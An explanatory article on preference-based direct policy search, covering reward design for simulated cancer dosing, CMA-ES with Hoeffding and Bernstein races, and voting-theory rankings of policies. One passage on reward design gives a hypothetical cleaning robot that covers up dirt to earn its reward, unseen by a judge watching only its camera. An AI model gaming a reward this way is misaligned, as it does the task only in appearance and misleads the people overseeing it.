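# Preference-based direct policy search with racing and dueling comparisons of policies

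## What problem was policy search from comparisons meant to solve?

Preference-based direct policy search is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. Most reinforcement learning depends on a reward, a numerical score for each step. This method uses only judgements that one trial run went better than another. An evolutionary search proposes policies, which are complete rules of behaviour, and a statistical procedure called a race picks out the best of them. The race keeps testing only the candidates whose standing is still in doubt. Róbert Busa-Fekete, Eyke Hüllermeier and three co-authors published the method in 2013 and 2014.

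### Reinforcement learning in one example

The group's main test problem was dosing a cancer drug in a simulated patient. Once a month, a program chooses how much of the drug to give. The *state* is the patient's condition at that moment, described here by two numbers, the size of the tumour and the level of toxicity (damage to the patient's general wellbeing). The *action* is the dose, from 0 to 1. A larger dose shrinks the tumour but raises the toxicity. The patient may die in any month, with a probability that rises with both numbers.

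A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, used policies of the form

π_θ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀs)),

where s is the state and θ is a vector of numbers, the policy's parameters. The formula weights tumour size and toxicity by the entries of θ and squeezes the result into a dose between 0 and 1. One choice of θ gives a rule that responds strongly to a large tumour, and another gives a rule that holds back when toxicity is high. *Direct policy search* looks for a good θ without first working out how valuable each state or each dose is, which is the more traditional route.

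Following a policy from the first month to the last gives a *rollout*, the complete sequence of states and actions:

h = (s⁽⁰⁾, a⁽¹⁾, s⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᵀ⁾, s⁽ᵀ⁾).

The number of steps T is the *horizon*, which was six months in the 2014 experiments. If the patient dies early, the final state repeats until the sequence reaches its full length. The same policy can lead to recovery in one rollout and death in the next, so a policy defines a probability distribution over rollouts, which an evaluator can only sample.

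Conventional reinforcement learning evaluates a policy by its rewards. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and the sum of these numbers over a rollout is the *return*, V(h). (Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this one counts every month equally.) The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which the program estimates by averaging over a batch of rollouts. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, an earlier article with the same main title, pointed out that this procedure discards a lot of information. It reduces each rollout to a single number, then reduces the distribution of those numbers to its mean. Without a trustworthy reward function, the first step is impossible, so there are no returns to average.

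### The price of a death

The dosing problem came with a reward function. The simulation is based on 2009 work by Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, and the monthly scores in the 2014 article are as follows.

| What happens in the month | Points |
|---|---|
| Toxicity falls, or rises by less than one half | +5 |
| Toxicity rises by more than one half | −5 |
| Tumour shrinks, or grows by less than one half | +5 |
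| Tumour grows by more than one half | −5 |
| The tumour is already gone | +15 |
| The patient dies | −60, in place of everything above |

Nothing in medicine fixes these figures, yet they determine which treatment scores higher. In an invented example, a cautious dosing rule causes no deaths, but tumour size and toxicity each rise by 0.4 a month, which earns 10 points a month and 60 over the six-month treatment. Under an aggressive rule, toxicity rises by 0.6 in the first month and then stays level, while the tumour disappears. Patients who survive score 0 in the first month and 25 in each of the other five, for a total of 125, but some die in the first month and score −60. The two rules have equal expected returns when the aggressive one kills about 35 per cent of its patients, and below that rate the aggressive one is better. If a death scored −600, the break-even rate would be about 9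 per cent, and at −6,000 it would be about 1 per cent. Whoever sets the penalty therefore also decides how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a cure, probably without meaning to.

An infinite penalty for death does not work either. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that it breaks the classic algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite value. In the simulator, no dosing rule reduces the risk of death to exactly zero, so every policy would have an expected return of minus infinity and none could be ranked above another.

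The figure of −60 became a stock argument for preferences. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, a paper of 2011, called it a "striking though telling example" of a largely arbitrary reward, and the 2012 article repeated the phrase. Cheng and three co-authors at Marburg and Darmstadt also supplied the alternative that Busa-Fekete's group later adopted, a rule for comparing two patients' treatments without any scores:

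- If one patient survives and the other does not, the survivor's treatment is better.
- If both die, neither treatment is better, and the two are incomparable.
- If both survive, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both the worst toxicity during treatment and the final size of the tumour. If each does better on one of them, the two are again incomparable.

Economists call the last condition Pareto dominance. It avoids the need to decide how much toxicity a given reduction in tumour size would justify. However, it leaves many pairs of rollouts unranked, whereas returns rank all rollouts, whether or not the ranking is meaningful.

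Comparisons do not remove the trade-off between survival and cure, however. The group ranked one policy above another if a random rollout of the first is more likely to beat a random rollout of the second than to lose to it. Suppose the two invented rules are compared this way, with patients who start in the same condition. A survivor of the aggressive treatment ends with no tumour and has had less toxicity than any patient on the cautious one, and so wins the comparison, while a patient who dies loses it. The aggressive rule therefore ranks higher as long as fewer than half of its patients die, which is a laxer limit than the 35 per cent implied by the −60. Survival does not have the full priority between two policies that it has between two patients. The designer no longer has to invent a numerical penalty for a death, which is a real gain, but the way the method counts wins still implicitly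 sets how much survival can be traded for cure.

Medicine is an extreme case of a common difficulty, in which people can rank outcomes but can't say how much better one is than another. Fürnkranz and colleagues gave an example from robot football, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody could say by how much. They also pointed to chess, where annotators of game collections mark moves as good, dubious or a blunder and positions as better for one side, but don't translate these marks into a percentage of games won.

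Wirth and colleagues add two problems with reward design that have little to do with outcomes that can't be given a numerical value. The first is that a program may earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt may cover the dirt up. The second is that a reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, and it is hard to balance the two in a single number. Comparisons help with the second problem because nobody has to design the guidance. Whether they help with the first depends on what the judge sees, since someone who watches only the robot's camera picture would also favour a robot that hides the dirt.

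### Three ways to use a preference

Wirth and colleagues divide the methods for learning from comparisons into three families, according to what each method learns.

One family works on the policies themselves. In the version by Busa-Fekete's group, the program runs two dosing rules, asks which of the resulting treatments was better, repeats this until it can rank the rules, and then proposes new rules near the best ones. It needs no model of the judge's taste, but a verdict on two particular rules says nothing directly about the next pair, so the method uses up a great many comparisons. (A Bayesian method by Wilson and colleagues from 2012 belongs here too. It keeps a probability distribution over policies and updates it after each answer, at the price of needing a sensible measure of distance between rollouts.)

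Another family of methods learns which action is better in a given state. For a patient with a certain tumour size and toxicity, the program might learn that a dose of 0.7 is better than one of 0.4, and it then gives the dose that wins the most comparisons. Cheng and colleagues used this approach in 2011, training a model to rank the available actions by comparing rollouts that began with different actions.

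The remaining family fits a utility function, which later work usually calls a reward model. This function gives any rollout a numerical score and is fitted so that the preferred rollout of each pair scores higher. The program can then score new treatments without asking anyone and pass the scores to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Any error in the fitted function carries over to the policy.

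These families differ in how they handle the credit assignment problem. When a judge prefers one six-month treatment to another, the preference doesn't show which of the six doses made the difference. Wirth and colleagues consider whole rollouts the easiest thing for a person to judge, because the outcome is visible, but this shifts the difficulty to the algorithm. A method that learns about single actions, or builds its utility function from scores for single steps, has to divide the credit among them. Ranking whole policies avoids this problem, since the algorithm only needs the information of which θ did better. This is a large part of the approach's appeal, but it is also one reason the approach needs so much data, because each answer from the judge provides only one win or loss for one pair of policies.

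The boundaries between types of preference-based methods were less settled when the Busa-Fekete method was new. In their preliminary 2013 survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz used only two classes, methods that relate policies to each other and methods that assign values. They placed the Busa-Fekete method in the first class and observed that most work until then had gone into the second.

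### Who built it, and what they called it

Busa-Fekete and his colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011. Weiwei Cheng, Hüllermeier and others wrote one. In the other, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag learned a utility function from an expert's comparisons of robot behaviour. Cheng and Hüllermeier, both at the University of Marburg, went on to develop the new method with Busa-Fekete, who listed addresses in Marburg and Szeged. Their co-authors were Balázs Szörényi, who had posts in Szeged and at the French institute INRIA in Lille, and Paul Weng, of Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris.

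Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013) first published the race on its own, in *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Atlanta. They presented it as a way to pick the best few from any set of options that can be compared in pairs, and tested it on ten seasons of German football results. They then applied it to policies in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, a short workshop paper at that year's European machine learning conference, ECML/PKDD. They built the race into an existing evolutionary search by Heidrich-Meisner and Igel and tried the result on the dosing problem, whose original rewards they described as "quite arbitrary". The full account, with proofs and further experiments, is the 2014 article in the journal *Machine Learning*, which received it in March 2013 and published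 it online in July 2014.

That delay explains why the papers list different universities for Hüllermeier. Both 2013 papers and the journal article give Marburg, but other papers from 2014 onwards give Paderborn. One of these, *PAC Rank Elicitation through Adaptive Sampling of Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and Hüllermeier, 2014), extended the approach from picking the top few options to ranking all of them. It still gives Busa-Fekete's address as Szeged; a later paper lists him at Paderborn as well.

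The group called its procedure *racing*, a term it took from Maron and Moore, who in 1994 had used races to choose between statistical models. "Dueling" comes from the related literature on bandit problems, which are named after the slot machine and involve repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. In the *dueling bandit* of Yue and colleagues (2012), the learner picks two options at a time and finds out only which one won. Wirth and colleagues describe the Busa-Fekete method in these terms, with each policy as an option and each comparison of rollouts from two policies as a duel.

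The authors were more reserved at first. In the journal article, they cite Yue and colleagues as related work but object that the model in that work assumes a consistent order among the options, with no cycles, along with further conditions on the win probabilities. The 2014 paper on ranking adds that the two approaches have different purposes. Yue's learner is penalized for every poor option it tries, so it has to balance learning against performing well. A race is a pure test phase in which only the final selection matters. But in the later paper from Paderborn, Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues wrote that they were following "the setting of the dueling bandits problem".

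## How did evolutionary policy search use races before preferences came in?

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used a race to decide how many rollouts to give each policy in an evolutionary search that relied on numerical rewards. Busa-Fekete and his colleagues later built on this method, which they abbreviated to EDPS, and replaced only the race.

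### One generation of the search

An evolution strategy is a random search that proceeds in rounds called generations. In each generation it draws a batch of candidates around its current best guess, tests them, and uses the better ones to decide where to draw the next batch. The variant used here, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), also adapts the shape of the region it searches. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) explains it step by step. When the candidates are policies, each is a parameter vector θ with n entries, and a generation runs as follows.

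1. **Sampling.** The algorithm draws λ vectors from a normal distribution, θ_k ~ m + σ·N(0, C). The mean m is the current best guess, the step size σ sets how far the candidates spread, and the covariance matrix C gives the cloud of candidates its shape. The cloud starts out round and later stretches in directions that have paid off.
2. **Ranking.** The algorithm runs the λ policies and orders them from best to worst.
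3. **Moving the mean.** The new mean is a weighted average of the best μ candidates, m ← w₁θ₁ + … + w_μθ_μ, where θ₁ is now the top-ranked vector. The weights add up to one and fall with rank. A common choice makes wᵢ proportional to ln(μ + 1) − ln(i), which for μ = 3 gives about 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12.
4. **Adapting the step size.** The algorithm keeps a running sum of the mean's recent moves, in which older moves count for less. If the sum is longer than a random ranking would produce, the moves point the same way and σ grows. If it is shorter, the moves cancel each other out and σ shrinks.
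5. **Adapting the covariance.** The update is

C ← (1 − c)C + (c/μ_c)·ppᵀ + c(1 − 1/μ_c)·Σ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ,

where p is a running sum of moves like the one in step 4, zᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate (divided by σ), and c and μ_c are constants. The term with p stretches the cloud along the path the search has been taking, and the sum stretches it towards this generation's winners.

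Most settings have default values. For a policy with 16 parameters, the default is 12 candidates, of which the best 6 determine the next mean. Apart from the settings for handling noise, the user only has to choose the initial step size.

### Only the ranking enters the update

The quality of the policies affects this procedure only through the ranking in step 2. Hansen points out that CMA-ES behaves the same after any change to the scores that preserves their order. For example, three policies with expected returns of 10, 20 and 90 lead to the same update as three with expected returns of 1, 2 and 3.

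This holds for the score of a whole policy but not for the scores of single rollouts. In the dosing example, a heavier penalty for a death can reverse the order of two policies, so the reward still determines which one wins, even though the evolution strategy never uses the score's numerical value. The Marburg group went on to build a procedure that ranks policies without returns and fits into step 2 without changing the rest of the search.

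Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning*, suggested that ranking has a different advantage, which is that it makes the search more robust to noise than methods that rely on estimated returns or on the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the return fastest). Their experiments with simple policies supported this hypothesis.

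The main rival in those experiments was the natural actor-critic, a leading gradient method of the time. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel had compared the two methods in *Evolution Strategies for Direct Policy Search*, using the task of balancing two poles on a moving cart. CMA-ES solved the task in 141 to 245 of 500 trials, depending on the initial step size. The natural actor-critic solved it in one or two of 500 trials with two of its settings and never with the others, but it worked very efficiently when it started close to a good solution. Guessing parameters at random solved the task in up to 191 trials when the range of guesses suited the problem, so CMA-ES had no overwhelming advantage over guessing. Because the task involved no randomness, these results are evidence of how well CMA-ES copes with a rugged search space but provide little evidence of how well it copes with noise.

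### From a fixed number of rollouts to a race

In most tasks, the same policy earns different returns in different rollouts, because the starting state varies, the environment is random or the observations are noisy. If each policy gets too few rollouts, a poor one can rank above a good one by luck and shift the mean in the wrong direction. Too many rollouts slow learning, because each generation takes longer. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel observed that the right number is usually impossible to know in advance. It can change as learning proceeds, and it differs between candidates, since a very bad policy can be identified in a few rollouts.

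Racing was an existing solution to a similar problem. In *Hoeffding Races*, Maron and Moore wanted to choose the most accurate of many statistical models without testing every model on every data point. They tested all the models on one point at a time, kept a running average of each model's error, and dropped a model once its error was clearly higher than the best model's. On a robot arm control problem, exhaustive testing of 95 models took 92,340 predictions, while the race took 15,637. On a problem of predicting pool shots, 75 of the 95 models were still in the race when the data ran out, and the race saved only about 10 per cent of the predictions. In every case, the model that exhaustive testing picked was among the survivors.

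Races therefore save the most evaluations when a few candidates stand out. They save fewer as an evolution strategy approaches a solution, because its candidates become more alike.

To decide when a difference is clear, the race puts a confidence interval around each average. Suppose a policy's returns always lie between two known limits that are R apart, and X̄ is its average return over t rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

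|X̄ − E[X]| ≤ R·√(ln(2/δ) / (2t)),

where E[X] is the true expected return. The inequality requires no other knowledge of how the returns vary. The interval narrows slowly, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

A race computes a new interval for every remaining candidate after every rollout, and any of these intervals could be wrong. Maron and Moore dealt with this through the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. If a race computes at most N intervals, it can allow each a chance of error of δ/N, and the total then stays within δ. The half-width of each interval becomes

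c = R·√(ln(2N/δ) / (2t)).

With λ candidates and at most t_limit rollouts each, N is at most λ·t_limit. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel reduced N during the race by leaving out the intervals that a candidate no longer needs once it has been selected or discarded.

They also changed the goal. Maron and Moore looked for a single best model, whereas CMA-ES needs the best μ of λ policies. The race runs every undecided policy once more, updates the intervals and applies two rules:

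- It selects a policy if the lower end of its interval is above the upper ends of at least λ − μ others.
- It discards a policy if the upper end of its interval is below the lower ends of at least μ others.

The race ends when it has selected μ policies or reached the cap. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel showed that the policies it selects are among the true best μ with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee applies to a single generation, not to the whole search. It also doesn't cover races that reach the cap, where the algorithm fills the remaining places with the undecided policies that have the highest averages.

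The cap changes from one generation to the next, starting at 3 rollouts. If a race ends without a full selection, the algorithm multiplies the cap by 1.5, up to a fixed maximum, which is 50 in most of the experiments. If the race succeeds, the algorithm divides the cap by 1.5, but never lowers it below 3.

### A small race with invented returns

Suppose four policies, A, B, C and D, compete for two places. Returns lie between 0 and 100, the permitted chance of error is 0.05 and the cap is 50 rollouts. Their average returns are 98, 90, 15 and 5, and for simplicity these stay constant. The race then runs as follows.

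| Rollouts per policy | Half-width | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 | 43.3 or more | None, because the intervals overlap too much |
| 25 | 42.4 | D can reach at most 47.4, below the lower ends for A (55.6) and B (47.6), so the race discards D |
| 26 | 41.3 | A's lower end (56.7) passes C's upper end (56.3), so the race selects A |
| 31 | 37.5 | B's lower end (52.53) passes C's upper end (52.47), so the race selects B and stops |

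The race takes 113 rollouts, compared with 200 if every policy had run 50 times. But it needed 25 rollouts to rule out a policy that averaged 5 out of 100 against policies that averaged 90 or more. If C had averaged 50, the race would still have discarded D after 25 rollouts, but it would have reached the cap without separating the other three. It would then have chosen A and B on their averages alone, after 175 rollouts in total, with no guarantee that they were the best two.

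Margins this wide are typical of the Hoeffding bound with so few rollouts. With five candidates, a cap of 50 and δ = 0.05, the half-width after 50 rollouts is 0.30R, so the race can separate two policies only if their average returns differ by about 60 per cent of the range. Before the 17th rollout, it cannot separate even a policy that always earns the maximum from one that always earns the minimum. Since the cap starts at 3, the first few generations always run to the cap and rank the policies by plain averages.

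### Hoeffding or Bernstein?

Maron and Moore themselves described the Hoeffding bound as correct but not very tight, in *The Racing Algorithm*, a later article. It allows for the worst case, in which returns jump between the two ends of the range. If a policy's returns vary little, a bound that takes this into account can be much narrower. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, proposed races based on the empirical Bernstein bound, which has the half-width

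s·√(2·ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R·ln(3/δ) / t,

where s is the standard deviation of the returns observed so far. The range R now appears only in the second term, which shrinks in proportion to t and not to its square root. With many rollouts and a standard deviation much smaller than R, the Bernstein interval is far narrower than Hoeffding's. With few rollouts the second term dominates, and the Hoeffding interval is narrower however little the returns vary. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) compared Hoeffding's bound with a later Bernstein bound by Maurer and Pontil, and in its test the Bernstein bound was weaker below 600 observations.

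Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tried both bounds in their policy search on two tasks. The Hoeffding race did better with a car in a valley, and the Bernstein race did better with a simulated swimmer. They explained that the car's random starting position made its returns vary widely relative to their range, which favoured the Hoeffding bound. On the swimmer, where returns varied less relative to their range, they found the Bernstein bound tighter.

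The explanation for the swimmer does not fit the formulas. With the five candidates and settings above, the second Bernstein term alone is 0.58R after 50 rollouts, nearly twice the full Hoeffding half-width, even if the returns do not vary. The swimmer tasks had more candidates, which makes both intervals wider. If the program followed the formulas, a Bernstein race with a maximum of 50 rollouts could never have selected or discarded a policy. It would have raised the number of rollouts from 3 to 50 over the first generations and ranked the policies by their averages. Either the program used a tighter bound than the published one, or the Bernstein race did better on the swimmer for some other reason.

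With enough samples, the Bernstein bound does have the expected advantage. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2011), in *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, ran races between ten artificial options with up to 50,000 samples each, and the Bernstein races were always more efficient. The same experiments showed a weakness in the original design, which tests the candidates after every new sample. Each test uses up part of the permitted chance of error, so frequent testing widens all the intervals. Races worked better when the number of samples grew faster than the number of tests, and quadratic growth gave the best results overall.

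### The experiments of 2009

The first task in the 2009 paper was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to get out of a valley. Each time step subtracts one point from the return, so a faster escape gives a higher return. The car starts at a random position and speed, and in a second version of the task the policy also receives noisy observations. In the other task, a chain of three or four segments floating on a liquid has to swim in a given direction by applying forces at its joints, and the return depends on its speed. All policies were linear, with 16 parameters for the three-segment swimmer and 30 for the four-segment one.

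Heidrich-Meisner and Igel compared the two races with random search, the natural actor-critic, and plain CMA-ES, which used a fixed number of rollouts per policy. They ran 500 trials per setting on the mountain car and 20 on the swimmers, and plotted each method's learning curve with its best setting. They report that the races clearly increased the speed of learning. On the mountain car with noisy observations, the races beat all the other methods. Without this noise, the natural actor-critic did exceptionally well, which they attribute to its starting close to an optimal policy.

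They also counted how many settings of each method worked reliably. On the mountain car, a setting passed if more than 80 per cent of its trials succeeded, and on the swimmers the threshold was 50 per cent.

| Task | Hoeffding race | Bernstein race | Plain CMA-ES | Natural actor-critic | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 18 of 32 | 60 of 96 | 7 of 28 |
| Mountain car, noisy observations | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 28 |
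| Swimmer, three segments | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 11 of 12 | none | none |
| Swimmer, four segments | unsuccessful | unsuccessful | 5 of 12 | none | none |

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel concluded that races made CMA-ES more robust as well as faster. The counts support the claim about robustness only on the mountain car without noisy observations, and even there the comparison is uneven, because the 32 settings of plain CMA-ES included some with a single rollout per policy and covered a wider range of initial step sizes than the races were tested with. On the mountain car with noisy observations, they tested plain CMA-ES only with its most effective number of rollouts, and it passed in every setting. The advantage of the race was that the user did not have to find that number first. Plain CMA-ES was more reliable on both swimmers.

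The races learned faster at first on the four-segment swimmer but then fell behind. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel suspected that the maximum of 50 rollouts per policy was too high. This is plausible because the default for 30 parameters is 14 candidates, so a generation at the maximum takes 700 rollouts, and the learning curves end at 5,000, after only about 7 such generations. Plain CMA-ES did best on this task with 10 rollouts per policy, or 140 per generation, which allows about 35 generations. When they varied the maximum for the Bernstein race, too high a value made updates use more rollouts and slowed learning needlessly. Users of the race therefore no longer had to fix the number of rollouts per policy, but they still had to choose a sensible maximum.

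Heidrich-Meisner and Igel ran the Hoeffding race on the mountain car with noisy observations, varying δ, the permitted chance of error, from 0.001 to 0.5. Unexpectedly, learning was faster with less strict values, although a δ of 0.5 allows the race to make a wrong selection half the time. They explain this by saying that the early phase of learning decides the overall result on such a simple task and does not require high confidence. With five candidates, a race at δ = 0.001 cannot decide anything before the 25th rollout, while one at δ = 0.5 can decide from the 11th. An evolution strategy can tolerate some wrong selections because it averages over several policies and draws a new batch in the next generation, but it cannot recover the rollouts used to avoid such mistakes.

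## Which policy is best when preferences run in circles?

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's race orders policies by their average returns. When a judge can only pick the better of two rollouts, there are no returns to average, so the evolution strategy needs another way to order whole policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues order them by which policy wins more often. This rule can produce a circle in which each policy beats the next, so they added a second rule, from voting theory, that gives a ranking even then.

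### From rollouts to policies

Suppose that two policies, X and Y, each produce one rollout, independently of each other. X beats Y if

P(X ≻ Y) > P(Y ≻ X),

where P(X ≻ Y) is the probability that the judge prefers the rollout of X. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this step a "lifting" of the preference relation from rollouts to policies.

The judge may also find two rollouts incomparable, for instance when both patients die. In that case each policy gets half a win, a device that Hemelrijk proposed in 1952 for ties in a statistical test. The win probability of X against Y is then

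S(X, Y) = P(X ≻ Y) + ½·P(X ⊥ Y),

where X ⊥ Y means that the two rollouts are incomparable. The win probabilities of the two policies now add up to one, and X beats Y exactly when S(X, Y) is greater than one half. The race estimates these probabilities from samples of rollouts.

Counting an incomparable pair as half a win for each policy never changes which policy beats which, but it makes the contest look closer. In an invented example, 30 per cent of patients survive under X and 20 per cent under Y, and the judge cannot rank one survivor above another. The patient on X is the only survivor in 24 per cent of comparisons and the patient on Y in 14 per cent. The other 62 per cent are incomparable, mostly because both patients die. X wins 63 per cent of the comparisons that have a winner, but S(X, Y) is only 0.24 + 0.31 = 0.55.

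In the ICML paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues also give each policy half a point when the judge is indifferent, a treatment they describe as neutral. Two recoveries judged equally good therefore count the same as two deaths. This is harmless if we only need to know which policy beats which, but it affects any ranking that uses the size of the win probability.

### A circle of three policies

Suppose a judge can rate every treatment outcome from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Three dosing rules each have three equally likely outcomes. Rule A leads to outcomes rated 2, 4 or 9, rule B to 1, 6 or 8, and rule C to 3, 5 or 7. Any two rules give nine equally likely pairs of outcomes.

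| Contest | Wins for the first rule | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 beats 1; 4 beats 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
| B against C | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
| C against A | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4; 7 beats 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three policies have a mean outcome of 5, so a race on average returns would not separate them. Pairwise comparisons produce a winner each time, but together they give no consistent ranking of the three.

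The judge in this example is consistent, since all nine outcomes lie on a single scale. The circle appears because counting wins leaves out how large each win is. If A's best outcome were 900 instead of 9, its mean would rise to 302, but C would still beat it in five of the nine comparisons. A judge whose preferences between rollouts contradict each other could also produce circles, but the 2014 article rules this out by assuming that those preferences form a partial order.

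When three policies beat each other in a circle and their outcomes lie on a single scale, the three win probabilities cannot all exceed about 0.618. At least one of the comparisons is therefore fairly close, and close comparisons take the most rollouts to decide.

### How voting theory ranks the candidates

Elections have the same problem when a majority of voters prefers the first candidate to the second, but other majorities prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrowed three concepts from the study of such elections.

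A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that no other candidate beats. The circle of A, B and C has none.

The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. Such a group always exists, because the full list of candidates leaves no candidates outside it to beat. In the circle, the Smith set contains all three policies. If one candidate beats all the others, it is the only member.

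The *Copeland score* of a candidate is the number of other candidates it beats. The scores are whole numbers, so they always give a ranking, although candidates can tie. The preference-based method ranks policies by this score.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues adopted the Copeland score in their 2013 workshop paper, but only their later journal article includes the result that justifies it. The result, which they credit to a 1997 book by Laslier, is that every member of the Smith set has a higher Copeland score than every candidate outside it. To prove this, suppose there are K candidates, m of them in the Smith set.

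1. Each member of the Smith set beats all K − m candidates outside it, so its score is at least K − m.
2. A candidate outside the set loses to all m members, and it cannot beat itself. That leaves at most K − m − 1 candidates that it can beat.
3. The lowest possible score inside the set is therefore at least one point higher than the highest possible score outside it.

We can illustrate this by adding a fourth dosing rule, D, with outcomes 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. It loses to each of the other three. The table shows how often the rule in each row beats the rule in each column.

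| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Copeland score | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5/9 | 4/9 | 6/9 | 2 | 0.56 |
| B | 4/9 | – | 5/9 | 7/9 | 2 | 0.59 |
| C | 5/9 | 4/9 | – | 8/9 | 2 | 0.63 |
| D | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | – | 0 | 0.22 |

The Smith set is A, B and C, which have equal Copeland scores, all higher than D's. An evolution strategy that selects three policies and weights them equally doesn't need to rank A, B and C against each other. But CMA-ES gives more weight to higher-ranked policies, so sampling error or an arbitrary tie-break determines which of the three has the most influence on the next generation. If the strategy selects only one or two policies, sampling error or the tie-break also determines which of the three are kept.

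### Average wins and a random walk

Copeland's rule was one of three that the group tried. In the ICML paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues also ranked options by their average win probability against all the others,

yᵢ = (1 / (K − 1))·Σ yᵢₖ,

where yᵢₖ is the win probability of option i against option k, and the sum runs over all k other than i. They call this the sum of expectations and describe it as a "soft" version of Copeland's ranking. In the example with four dosing rules, it breaks the tie and ranks C first, then B, then A. The contests within the circle balance out exactly, so this order depends entirely on how often each rule beats D.

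The third rule is based on PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A walker moves from option to option, choosing each rival with a probability proportional to how often that rival beats the current option. The rule ranks the options by the share of time the walker spends at each over many steps, which is larger for options that beat strong rivals. (The printed formula has an indexing error that prevents the probabilities from adding up to one, so this description follows the reading that makes the rule work.) If the walker always has to move, A, B and C each get about 28 per cent of the time in the example, and D gets 15 per cent. C's frequent wins against D add little to its share because the walker is seldom at D.

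The three rules can select different options as the best on real data. The group used results from ten seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, from 2002 to 2012, and kept only the eight teams that played in every season. Each pair of these teams met 20 times, which gives 140 matches per team. A draw counts as half a win.

| Team | Wins | Draws | Wins plus half the draws | Copeland rank | Average-win rank | Random-walk rank |
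|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern München | 77 | 30 | 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Borussia Dortmund | 56 | 35 | 73.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Bayer Leverkusen | 55 | 36 | 73 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| VfB Stuttgart | 55 | 32 | 71 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Schalke 04 | 54 | 39 | 73.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Werder Bremen | 52 | 37 | 70.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| VfL Wolfsburg | 44 | 30 | 59 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hannover 96 | 30 | 35 | 47.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

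Bayern comes first under every rule, and the bottom three places never change, but the other two teams in the top three depend on the rule. They are Stuttgart and Dortmund under Copeland's rule, Dortmund and Schalke under the average, and Leverkusen and Schalke under the random walk.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the teams in the middle were very close. Dortmund and Schalke both have 73.5, so the average rule cannot separate them, although the published ranking lists Dortmund second and Schalke third. The choice of rule therefore matters most where the candidates are nearly equal, which is also where a wrong selection does the least harm. The published table gives no results for individual pairs of teams, so it does not show whether any teams formed a circle.

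The rules can disagree even when the candidates are not close, because Copeland's rule counts a win probability of 51 per cent the same as one of 99 per cent. Three more invented dosing rules show this. Rule P cures 51 per cent of patients and kills the other 49 per cent. Under Q and R, no patient is cured or dies, and Q leads to a better result than R in 99 per cent of comparisons. P beats both Q and R with probability 0.51, because a cured patient does better than anyone on the other two rules. P has a Copeland score of 2 and Q has a score of 1, so P ranks first under Copeland's rule. Q ranks first under the average rule, because its average win probability is 0.74, against 0.51 for P.

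Most doctors would surely choose Q, and the average rule also ranks Q first, but its ranking has nothing to do with the deaths under P. If R drops out, the averages become 0.51 for P and 0.49 for Q, and P ranks first again. The average rule also lacks the property that justifies Copeland's, since it places P second even though P is a Condorcet winner. No method of adding up wins can measure how much worse a death is than an uncured tumour.

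### Does a best policy exist at all?

The Smith set and the Copeland score apply to a finite list of candidates, such as the policies in one generation. But a policy search covers infinitely many policies, one for every setting of θ. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore also gave two sets of conditions under which a Condorcet winner exists among all of them.

The first result allows *randomised policies*. A randomised policy draws θ from a probability distribution once, before the first month, and then follows the resulting rule for the whole treatment. A Condorcet winner exists among these policies under five conditions:

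- The possible states form a list, which may be infinite. (Mathematicians call such a set countable.)
- The probability of moving from one state to another changes continuously with the action.
- The action that the policy chooses in each state changes continuously with θ.
- θ comes from a compact region, which here means one that is closed and bounded.
- The judge's preferences depend only on the states in a rollout, not on the actions.

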